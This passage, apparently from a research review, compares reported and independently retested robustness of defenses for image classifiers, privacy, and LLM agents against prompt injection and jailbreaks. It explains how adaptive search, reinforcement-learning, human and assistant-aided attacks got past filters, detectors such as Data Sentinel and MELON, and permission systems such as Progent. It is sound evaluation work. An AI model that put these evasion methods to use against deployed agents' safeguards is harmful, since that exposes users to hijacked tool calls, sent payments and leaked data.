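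All seven defenses had obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design kept attackers from getting a useful gradient but did not remove the adversarial examples. Some used steps that have no proper gradient. Others added randomness, so the gradient changed from one run to the next, or chained so many calculations together that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large.

Thermometer encoding replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A very small change to the value usually leaves the row unchanged, so an attacker can't use the gradient to work out how to alter the picture. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient, but still ran each picture through the real defense. The defense's developers had reported 80% robust accuracy for a version also trained on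 adversarial examples. The new attack reduced it to 30%.

The developers' own results showed that their direct attack on the defended network was too weak. It left accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples made for a different network cut it to 67%. A direct attack uses more information about the defended network, so it should have lowered accuracy at least as much. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list other signs of a weak attack, such as failing even when it can change the image without limit.

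Two more of the defenses had similar gaps. Accuracy fell from 46% to 9% for PixelDefend, which tries to clean a picture before classifying it, and from 32.8% to zero for a defense that randomly resized and padded each picture. The second defense's developers had dismissed an attack covering many more of the random patterns as "computationally impossible." Athalye, Carlini and Wagner carried out such an attack by averaging the gradient over random samples of the patterns. Developers with a stake in a defense may accept such an obstacle more readily, but the published papers can't show whether that happened here.

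### Adversarial training

The two defenses that survived in 2018 both used adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) developed the better-known version in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. At each training step, they ran PGD against the current network, then adjusted the network to classify the resulting pictures correctly. Mathematically, they minimized the average, over all pictures, of the largest error that a permitted change can cause. Because the attack adapts to the network throughout training, the network can't just learn to resist a fixed set of examples.

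In the 2018 retest, this network kept a robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10. A stronger attack in 2020 lowered the reported figure from 47.04% to 44.04%, and the figure for a similar network on handwritten digits from 89.62% to 88.50%. Mądry and colleagues had tested their own defense and had as much reason as other developers to want a good result, but according to Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, they had also run all the checks for obfuscated gradients. Their case shows that a developer's own test can be accurate to within a few percentage points.

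The defended network classified 87% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with about 95% for a good undefended network, and the 2020 attack still fooled it on about half of the pictures it had classified correctly. Training against one type of change gives little protection against others.

Adversarial training works only if the attack used in training is strong. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training scored 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone, because the developers had trained the network against their own weaker attack. Their attack therefore weakened the defense and also made it look stronger than it was.

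### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests

Developers responded to these retests by using adaptive attacks more often. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To see whether the new tests were good enough, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses from three leading conferences. For variety, they took only one from any group that seemed likely to fail in the same way. They reported results for every defense they chose, and they defeated all thirteen.

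Most of the developers had tried adaptive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues found none in at least three of the papers. The table lists defenses for which they give comparable figures.

| Defense | Reported robust accuracy | Retested | Problem with the original attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Relied on gradients the defense had made useless |
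| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Rounding errors spoiled the gradient |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | Too few steps, and too small |
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% | Averaged the results of failed attacks |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | About 50% | 32% | Did not average over the defense's randomness |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, integrated version | 30% | 11% | Tried to fool detectors that did not matter |
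| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 55% | 37% | Could reach its goal without causing an error |

The retest of ensemble diversity, a defense that combines several networks trained to differ in their predictions, shows how much measured robustness can depend on an attack's settings. Tramèr and colleagues started from the developers' own code. Tripling the step size reduced robust accuracy from 48% to 26%, nearly half of the total drop. Raising the number of steps from 10 to 50 reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Making three attempts on each picture lowered it to 7%, and a different type of attack, repeated a few times, reduced it to zero.

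Other mistakes were much harder to see. Tramèr and colleagues expected asymmetrical adversarial training to survive their evaluation, and they write that its developers "seemed to have done everything right." The defense uses a separate detector for each category of picture, and an attacker has to fool only the detector for the category the classifier chooses. The developers' attack tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong categories, which wasted much of the change it was allowed to make to the picture. Careful, honest developers could easily make this mistake.

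Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defenses. One team did not reply, and the others agreed that the attacks worked. Their agreement is useful confirmation because the attackers also had a stake in the result. Carlini, who co-wrote all three retests described so far, had built a career on breaking defenses. Aleksander Mądry, whose own defense was the main rival to several of the thirteen, co-wrote this one.

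### One attack on 49 models

Results from defenses chosen to illustrate different ideas can't show how large the gap is for a typical defense. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, come closest to measuring that gap. They ran one standard attack, AutoAttack, on more than 50 models from 35 recent papers, without selecting for models that looked weak.

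AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts a defense as successful on a picture only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these also avoids a common problem in which a very confident network's gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The third attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and doesn't use the gradient, so obfuscating the gradient doesn't protect against it. The user has no settings to tune, which removes one of the main ways a tester can weaken an attack.

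Croce and Hein list reported and retested figures for 49 models that involve no randomness. The gaps are distributed as follows:

| Fall in robust accuracy | Models |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 percentage point, or none | 5 |
| 1 to 5 points | 23 |
| 5 to 10 points | 8 |
| 10 to 30 points | 5 |
| More than 30 points | 8 |

The median fall in accuracy was 3.9 percentage points and the mean was 10.6. The 13 models whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points account for about three-quarters of the total decline. In the worst case, a handwritten-digit classifier's accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. Only one model did better than reported, by 0.03 points, and its developers had used an attack that took far more computation than AutoAttack.

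The gaps were larger for defenses that use randomness. Croce and Hein give nine results for these, with falls of 5.9 to 37.7 points and a median of 22.6. However, the nine results come from only three papers, and six of the results come from one paper whose reported figures Croce and Hein had to estimate.

The typical gap was about 4 points, but the highest reported figures were among the least reliable. At the usual limit on CIFAR-10, the two highest were 68.7% and 66.9%. AutoAttack reduced them to 36.5% and 26.9%, both well below the 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Someone who chose the best defense by its developers' figures would have picked one worse than this established method.

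The sample is incomplete because several developers did not reply or could not supply a model or code. If the missing defenses were weaker than average, the true gaps between reported and retested accuracy are larger. Some papers contributed more than one model. Croce and Hein were also promoting their own attack, although anyone can rerun it.

### Weak attacks without a stake

It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the developers' stake. AutoAttack needed about as much computing as the original tests did on average, so a lack of computing alone doesn't explain the gap. But most of the developers could not have used its two versions of PGD, which were new. Even the carefully tested network of Mądry and colleagues lost 3 points. Any sound result may lose about that much when attacks improve, which would account for most of the median gap but not for falls of 30 points.

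Testers who had not built the defenses also ran weak attacks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues mention an independent comparison of several defenses that in a few cases found higher robustness than the developers had reported. A public leaderboard with a different attack, which uses only the network's final answers, also tended to show higher robustness than the original papers. Some of the inflation in developers' results must therefore come from the difficulty of attacking well, which also affects testers with no stake in the defense.

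### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench, launched in 2020, made AutoAttack a routine test. Its organizers run the attack independently of each model's developers, and by 2021 they had published more than 120 results. They measured robust accuracies of 66.58%, 65.88% and 64.64% for the top three CIFAR-10 entries at that time. The developers' own figures were slightly lower, at 66.56%, 65.87% and 64.58%, because they had combined AutoAttack with another attack. These are only three models from two papers, but they suggest that the gap between developers' and independent results can almost disappear when both use the same strong test.

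The leaderboard is this reliable partly because it excludes defenses that are hard to test. It does not accept models that have zero gradients, use randomness, or run an optimization procedure on each picture before classifying it. Developers may also learn to build defenses that resist AutoAttack but few other attacks. To guard against this, the organizers flag results that look unreliable, invite outsiders to try adaptive attacks, and list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model.

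Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since no single method defeated all thirteen defenses they studied. The results for k-Winners Take All support this. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of one model with this defense to 18.5%, and a longer run of Square Attack reduced it to about 8%. The attack that Tramèr and colleagues wrote for the defense reduced another model's accuracy to 0.16%. But for ME-Net with adversarial training, Croce and Hein reduced accuracy to 26.3% with AutoAttack, compared with 32% under the custom attack. Neither automated nor custom attacks are always stronger, so a good test should include both.

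*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) presents AutoAE, a method that chooses and combines attacks automatically instead of by hand. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as still the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness, and finds that robust models remain less accurate on ordinary images than undefended ones, although the difference has shrunk.

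### Privacy defenses

The same problem has since appeared in tests of privacy defenses. Models can memorize parts of their training data, which helps an attacker infer whether a particular record was in that data. This is called a membership inference attack. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni and colleagues (2024) retested defenses that are meant to prevent these attacks but offer no mathematical guarantee. Many of the developers had tested their defenses with outdated attacks or had not adapted the attacks to the defense.

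Average scores also hid the risk, because they hardly change when a defense protects most people's records well but exposes a few unusual ones. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025), which summarizes the retest, says that such evaluations can underestimate leakage by orders of magnitude.

Aerni and colleagues found much more leakage than the developers had reported, and the defenses ranked in a completely different order than in the developers' comparisons. None of the defenses could compete with a well-tuned version of DP-SGD, an established method that adds noise during training to limit what a model learns from any one record.

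Nasr and colleagues judged in 2025 that adaptive testing of language-model defenses was worse than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier. One reason is that automated attacks are slower and less reliable on text than on images. Small changes to a picture have gradual effects that an attacker can follow, while changing a word can alter a model's response unpredictably.

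## Twelve language-model defenses retested by another team

Nasr and colleagues released their retest of twelve defenses in October 2025 and published it at USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, in 2026. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but in the retest, the rates for most of the defenses exceeded 90%. The gap could come from the change of testers or the change of attacks. The paper's detailed results make it possible to separate these two explanations for some of the defenses.

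### The defenses and the attacks

Three of the defenses change only the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that show the model which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and RPO adds a protective passage that its developers optimized against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that classify text as safe or unsafe.

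The remaining two, Data Sentinel and MELON, depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarize what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool calls, they probably came from the returned text rather than the user, so MELON raises an alarm.

In each attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes a text, runs it against the defended system, scores the result, and revises the most promising attempts. Nasr and colleagues did this in four ways, and for each defense they chose the one they thought most likely to work.

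A gradient attack calculates which wording changes would make the model more likely to give the answer the attacker wants. This method is unreliable on text, and the team used it only on RPO. In a reinforcement-learning attack, a second language model writes the attacks, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of text that scored well. The team ran this attack for 32 sessions of five attempts on each case.

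The search attack used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, without training it further. Gemini wrote variations on earlier attempts, eight at a time, another model scored them from 1 to 10, and a database kept the best ones while preserving some variety. The search could query the defended agent up to 800 times per case. The fourth method was a contest in which people wrote the attacks.

None of these methods was fundamentally new. Nasr and colleagues argue that existing ideas are enough to break the defenses if the attacker adapts them and puts in the effort.

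### Results

| Type | Defense | Attack | Static or weaker attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Injection | 28% | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Injection | 21% | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Jailbreak | 0% | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreak | 8% | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Injection | 62% | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Injection | 5% (developers: 2%) | 96% |
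| Filter | Protect AI | Injection | 15% | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Injection | 26% | 94% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Injection | 0% | 71% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Injection | 28% | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Injection | 0% | Over 80% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Injection | 0% | 89% |

Nasr and colleagues, not the developers, produced most of the static figures. They ran both the static and the adaptive attack on eight of the defenses, using 80 AgentDojo cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the agent in these tests, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. For RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel, the static or weaker figures come from the paper's main chart. Willison (2025) lists the chart's values in *New prompt injection papers*. According to the chart's caption, these figures are for the weaker attacks considered in the original papers.

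The chart exaggerates the change for Model Armor, because it shows a static rate of 0% where the paper's detailed table has 28%. StruQ's rate was already 62% under the weaker attack, so the retest changed its result less than most.

The adaptive attack also worked on models with no defense. On an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack succeeded in 30% of cases and the adaptive search attack in 100%. The rise from 28% to 99% with Spotlighting therefore mostly reflects a stronger attack that would also have worked without the defense. The seven defenses that can be added to Gemini cut static attack success by almost half, from 30% to an average of 17%, but cut adaptive attack success only from 100% to 90%. A developer who reported the reduction under static attack would have overstated the relative reduction under adaptive attack about fourfold.

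| Setup | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries to first success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack success, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 74% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 30 | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 21 | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 46 | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 20 | 71% |

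PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini, but it nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Many of the successful injections looked like routine business notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text.

Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defenses made models no more robust, but Spotlighting lowered the search attack's success on GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, from 75% to 47%. They believe a larger budget would break this model too, which is plausible but untested. They ran the search only once per case, although its results varied a lot between runs.

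### Changing the tester and changing the attack

Nasr and colleagues report that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The 1% figure comes from Spotlighting on the MetaSecAlign model, where the static attack succeeded only 5% of the time even without Spotlighting. The search attack succeeded 99% of the time against the same combination.

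The same team obtained both figures with the same model, defense and cases, changing only the attack. They wanted to show that existing tests were misleading and had nothing to gain from making Spotlighting look good, yet they still measured a rate of 1% with the static attack.

MetaSecAlign's results show roughly how much of the whole gap appeared with the change of tester and how much with the change of attack. Its developers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's static attacks. Nasr and colleagues got 5% with a static attack and 96% with the search. The total difference is 94 percentage points, of which 3 appeared when the tester changed and 91 when the attack changed. Even the 3 points may have nothing to do with the tester, because the retest left out AgentDojo's banking cases, and on 80 cases the difference is two or three successful attacks.

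An independent evaluation can be as misleading as a developer's if it uses the same weak attack. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, with or without a defense. An independent evaluator who ran only this test would have concluded that the model was secure, even though the search attack broke the undefended model in 75% of cases.

A developer's stake may still influence the decision to stop testing, even if it doesn't affect the result of any particular attack. Nasr and colleagues ran the static attack as a baseline and always meant to go further, while a developer who gets 2% can stop there and publish.

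### The human contest

More than 500 people took part in the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. Participants typed a text into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it read the text, and tried again. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. Shorter successful attacks scored more points, which encouraged people to keep improving them.

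Each challenge was beaten by at least one participant. Nasr and colleagues could compare people with the search attack in 29 scenarios. The participants together succeeded in all 29, while the search, with 800 queries per scenario, succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors the participants, since hundreds of people could try each scenario while the search had one run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

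The contest also shows how much a defense's result depends on what the tester counts. In the challenge for MELON, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on, and 0.4% succeeded with MELON in place. A developer could accurately report that MELON stopped more than 99% of attempts by motivated people. But if each attempt independently had a 0.4% chance of success, 500 attempts would produce at least one success about 87% of the time, and one may be enough to cause serious harm if the agent can send money or delete files.

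However, success rates per submission are a poor way to compare defenses. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no defense and 23.8% with PromptGuard. A filter is very unlikely to make an agent easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects who took part and what they had already learned from the undefended version.

### Computing power, feedback and knowledge

The retest gave attackers advantages that many of the original developers had not assumed, including more computing power. Nasr and colleagues set no strict limit on it because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much computation that would take. They argue that a defense that fails after a cluster of processors runs an attack for a day is not secure in the way a good cipher is.

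Many of the attacks needed few queries. Half of the successful searches against Spotlighting on Gemini took 14 queries or fewer, about the same as with no defense. PIGuard raised the median to 46. These medians leave out failed searches, so they understate how many queries a typical attack needs, but the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The developers could have run tests of this size.

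The feedback available to the attacks is a more serious limit on the comparison. When the search attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which showed whether a change of wording had helped. Someone attacking a commercial service would normally not see that score. Some of the reinforcement-learning attacks also used the model's internal probabilities, including the probability of Data Sentinel's hidden key. The retest therefore measures what a very well-informed attacker could do, and some real attackers would do worse.

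The results for MELON give an idea of how much information about a defense's design helps an attack. On Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the static attack succeeded against MELON in 23% of cases. The search succeeded in 76% without any information about the defense, and in 95% when the attacking model had information about how MELON worked. Searching therefore accounted for 53 of the 72 additional percentage points, and the design information for the other 19.

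### The choice of defenses

Nasr and colleagues chose the twelve defenses to cover a range of techniques rather than at random, so an average of their results would not describe a typical defense. There is no equivalent here of Croce and Hein's retest, in which they ran one attack on dozens of image classifiers without picking the weak ones. The twelve defenses also used different benchmarks, and Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking them by score.

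Nasr and colleagues left out an important group of systems that commit the agent to a plan before it reads any outside text. These include AgentDojo's tool filter and CaMeL, which five of the retesters had co-written. In most of the selected cases, an injection could not have changed such a plan, so the attack was bound to fail. Nasr and colleagues note that these systems suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to decide what to do next from what it has just read.

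The failure of all twelve is therefore weak evidence about defenses that don't rely on a model's judgment. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that made over 20,000 attempts against nine setups. It eventually beat every defense in which the model had to protect itself. The only defense it didn't beat was ordinary program code that checked the model's answers before users saw them, which let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. The task was to keep secrets out of the answers, which code can check more easily than whether an agent should send a particular email. Narisetty and colleagues also found that a hand-written adaptive attack on Progent, a permission system, did no better than the static one.

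The retesters had an interest in the result, because a defense that survived would have weakened their argument. Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, had led retests of image-classifier defenses. But some members of the team also had ties to three of the defenses, all of which did badly. The paper cites a guide by Sander Schulhoff, a team member, as its source for Prompt Sandwiching. Chawin Sitawarin had co-written StruQ, and several members worked for Google, which sells Model Armor. A successful attack is also harder to dispute than a failed one, because anyone can see whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email.

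### Eight defenses on two small agents

Six months earlier, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) at the University of Illinois had reached a similar result with different methods. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* tested eight defenses on 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark that two of the team had helped to build. In half of the cases the attacker wants the agent to do something harmful, such as making a payment, and in the other half the attacker wants it to find private data and send it out.

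They used two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Without a defense, ordinary injections succeeded in 56% of cases on Vicuna and 9% on Llama. Most of the defenses lowered these rates, to as little as 12% on Vicuna. When Zhan and colleagues optimized the injections against each defense, success rose above 50% for every defense on both models. (They left out two of the eight defenses on Llama, whose fixed conversation format already separates tool results from the rest of the text.)

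These attacks had full access to the weights of the agent and the detectors, so they could use gradients. The rise from 9% to over 50% on Llama therefore partly measures how vulnerable the model is to optimized text, whatever the defense. Zhan and colleagues addressed this for two of the defenses by comparing text optimized against the undefended agent with text optimized against the defense.

One of them, a perplexity filter, flags text that a language model finds improbable. It works against many optimized attacks because they look like gibberish. Text optimized for the undefended agent succeeded against the filter 24% of the time on Vicuna and 22% on Llama. Text optimized to get past the filter read more like normal language and succeeded 76% and 61% of the time. The other defense uses a model to paraphrase outside text before the agent reads it. On Llama, optimizing for this defense raised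 the success rate from 8% to 54%. Both kinds of attack used heavy computation, so most of these increases must come from adapting the attack to the defense.

Both retests included Protect AI's detector, and the two teams broke it with quite different attacks. In Zhan and colleagues' test, it caught 61% of ordinary injections but only 1% of adapted ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama.

The study can't show how far developers overstate their results, because Zhan and colleagues mostly built the defenses themselves from published descriptions and didn't compare their results with the developers' figures. They also didn't measure how well the agents did ordinary work, or test several defenses together. But as in the retest on AgentDojo, the tester stayed the same while the attack changed, and the success rates rose sharply.

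### Static and adaptive rates in a 2026 comparison

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, published in June 2026, compares static and adaptive attacks on seven of the twelve defenses. The researchers ran five static and six adaptive attacks on two small open models and recorded the highest success rate for each kind.

| Defense | Qwen3-4B, static | Qwen3-4B, adaptive | Llama-3.1-8B, static | Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive |
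|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% | 30.5% | 35.0% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% | 19.3% | 20.0% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% | 3.1% | 35.0% |
| Data Sentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% | 23.1% | 25.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% | 6.4% | 32.5% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% | 9.3% | 20.0% |

Across the seven defenses, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% under static attack to 41.8% under adaptive attack on Qwen, and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama. The three defenses with the lowest static rates all became much weaker. On Llama, PIGuard had the lowest static rate and seemed to remove about 90% of the risk, but it was the worst of the seven under adaptive attack, leaving the agent as vulnerable as it was without it. Prompt Sandwiching's rate hardly changed on either model.

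Some of the average increase comes from the choice of cases. The researchers ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, because adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run. They picked those 40 from cases where a static attack had worked on the undefended model, so the adaptive rates would probably be lower on the full set. With only 40 cases, a single case changes a defense's rate by 2.5 percentage points, so small differences between defenses mean little.

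The adaptive rates are still far below those in the 2025 retest, where MetaSecAlign's rate reached 96%. The search in the 2026 study had 200 queries per case instead of 800, and succeeded in only 57.5% and 35% of cases on the undefended models. The attack was probably weaker, or the small models may often have been unable to finish the attacker's task. The researchers were proposing their own defense and so had a reason to want its competitors to fail, but their attacks did less damage to those competitors than an outside team's had.

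Attacks called "adaptive" vary widely in strength. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) says they are hard to compare when few teams release code that others can run. An attack from an existing toolkit broke 2 of 80 scenarios, while the researchers' own optimizing attack broke 6 with a limit of 25 queries.

An adaptive attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defense. In *RAISED* (2026), a paper on a defense that trains the model, the developers tried a published reinforcement-learning attack. The attack received no reward on most combinations of model and defense, so it had nothing to learn from. The developers did not count these failures as evidence of robustness, and limited their claims to static attacks.

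## Defense authors who attack their own defense

Nasr and colleagues advise developers to try to break their own defenses by hand, since the person who proposes a defense is often in the best position to find its weaknesses. A developer has the code, knows which shortcuts went into it and can try as many attacks as she likes. But she has little to gain if an attack succeeds. Some developers have followed this advice. Other teams have since run their own attacks on two of these developers' defenses, Data Sentinel and Progent.

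### Data Sentinel

DataSentinel screens a text before the agent's main model reads it. It tells a separate detection model to repeat a secret key, such as the random string DGDSGNH, and to ignore the text that follows. If that text contains an injection, the detection model tends to follow the injection and fails to repeat the key, which raises an alarm. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained the detection model to be unusually easy to hijack, so that it would react to almost any injection. They alternated between optimizing an injection to evade the current detector and updating the detector to catch it. Adversarial training, one of the few image-classifier defenses to survive retesting, works similarly, so there was reason to expect a good result.

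The developers then wrote three adaptive attacks, assuming an attacker who knew everything, including the weights of both models, except the key. Two of the attacks were hand-written, and the third used GCG to optimize the text. In all three, the attacker wanted the agent to do sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative) instead of the user's task. For six of the seven user tasks, the detector missed between 0% and 6% of the injections. For the seventh, which was also sentiment analysis, it missed 87% of the optimized ones. Liu and colleagues disclosed this as a limitation, explaining that when the two tasks are the same, the attacker needs only misleading data, so there is no injected instruction to detect.

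Three months later, Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, attacked detectors of this type with hand-written text, without any optimization or access to the models' weights. Their best results cut detection to 1.5% and made the agent carry out the attacker's task 88% of the time. Liu and colleagues had tested two weaker hand-written attacks that also tried to make the detector return its key and the agent obey the injection, and the detector had caught every attempt. A developer who sees a miss rate of zero has little reason to try another wording.

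Choudhary and colleagues also argue that the defense's main innovation, training the detection model to obey injections, made that model easier for an attacker to control.

Nasr and colleagues attacked Data Sentinel on sentiment analysis and spam detection, two tasks that its developers, Liu and colleagues, had used in their tests. The attack evaded the detector every time and made the model do one task when the user had asked for the other, with over 80% accuracy on both, about the same as with no defense. Liu and colleagues had reported missing at most 1% of injections when the user wanted spam detection and the attacker wanted sentiment analysis, so a different choice of tasks can't explain the gap. Effort may explain part of it, because Liu and colleagues ran their optimization for 50 steps, a tenth of a standard GCG run.

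*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that Data Sentinel also did badly against ordinary static attacks on a different benchmark, AgentDojo, where it missed 48.8% of the injections. Three of Data Sentinel's five developers co-wrote that paper, which proposed a newer defense. Their original paper on Data Sentinel had reported almost no misses. The difference need not reflect their motives, since they had built Data Sentinel around short language tasks that are quite different from AgentDojo's cases, though AgentDojo was already available when they published the first paper.

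### Coding assistants as attackers

A developer may sincerely try to break a defense and not think of the attack that works. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, describes an easy way to get ideas for attacks. The researchers gave AI coding assistants such as Claude Code the code of three defenses, Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT (which has a language model write the agent's permission rules). The assistants found hidden prompts and assumptions in the code and wrote ordinary-language attacks that exploited them.

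*Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that these attacks raised success rates by up to 50–60%, though some of the defenses may have held up better. The finding is consistent with the earlier retest of MELON, in which the search attack did better when it had information about the defense's design.

A developer can run this kind of test before publishing, without being an expert attacker. The assistant has no career stake in the defense, but the developer still writes the assistant's instructions and decides when it has tried hard enough.

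### Progent

Progent is a permission system that checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs, and blocks any call that no rule allows. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. One of those emails contains an injection telling the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to do so, but the rules allow only reading emails and posting to the user's own Slack account, so Progent blocks the call. The agent still posts the summary.

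In Progent, a language model writes the first rules from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. The revisions are the obvious target for an attack, because the model reads tool results that may contain injections. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, a 2026 paper by another group of researchers, warns that hostile tool results may lead Progent to relax its own restrictions. To guard against this risk, Progent uses a logic solver to check whether each revision would allow anything that the old rules did not. Revisions that only tighten the rules take effect automatically, and the rest, which made up 6% of revisions on AgentDojo, need approval.

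In their main test, the developers approved all of these revisions automatically, to imitate a careless user. Attack success on AgentDojo still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. When a person reviewed the rules and each expansion, it fell to zero. The developers then tried three adaptive attacks on the model that revises the rules, again with automatic approval. One borrowed an idea from Choudhary and colleagues' attack on Data Sentinel. Another used AgentVigil, an automated attack program that four of Progent's seven developers helped create. Success rates rose only slightly, to between about 0.5% and 4.2% according to Narisetty and colleagues.

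Automatic approval is a severe test, but it removes the logic solver's guarantee. The low rates in these tests therefore depended partly on the rule-writing model resisting the injections, a kind of protection that adaptive attacks have often defeated elsewhere.

Shi, He and colleagues also made two changes to AgentDojo's scoring, and disclosed both. They regraded one attack by hand because the benchmark counted a blocked call as a success, which was a real error. They also left out two attacks that try to steer the agent toward a particular hotel, arguing that an attacker who controls a hotel's listing could simply change the listing. The argument is reasonable, but a permission system can do little about such attacks, so leaving them out probably helped Progent's score.

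### The Progent reproduction

Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test in 2026, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the rules. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and averaged the results of three runs.

| | No defense, static attack | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
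| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The workspace cases lower the averages but don't test the defense, because the model didn't follow the injections there even without protection. In the other two settings, banking and Slack, Progent stopped about 90% and about 80%, respectively, of the static attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

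The result for the adaptive attack is harder to interpret. Narisetty and colleagues disguised the attacker's request as a routine step the user had already approved, so that the rule-writing model would allow it. They suspect that the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey, but they did not run the same attack on the undefended agent to check. If the attack succeeded only 5% of the time with no defense, a rate of 2.6% with Progent would be weak evidence that Progent can withstand adaptive attacks.

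The reproduction differs most from the original in how much the defense hampered the agent. Progent's developers reported that the agent remained about as useful as before. In the reproduction, the share of user tasks completed under attack fell by two-fifths, and the defended agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The reproduction's small model may have written poor rules; the developers had used GPT-4o. Narisetty and colleagues also cite AgentDyn, a benchmark of more realistic tasks, whose creators found that Progent and similar systems had trouble assigning rules and blocked too much legitimate work.

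None of Progent's developers took part in the reproduction. But Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds its own security tools on the same approach, so they had a reason to want it to succeed. They describe the result as one small data point and say that a stronger, optimized attack could still get through.

### Rules outside the model

A permission system should hold up better than a detector, because an attacker can try endless wordings to get past a detector. If a rule allows messages only to Alice, no wording will help, because the rule checks only the recipient. The attacker has to get the rule changed or find something harmful that the rules already allow.

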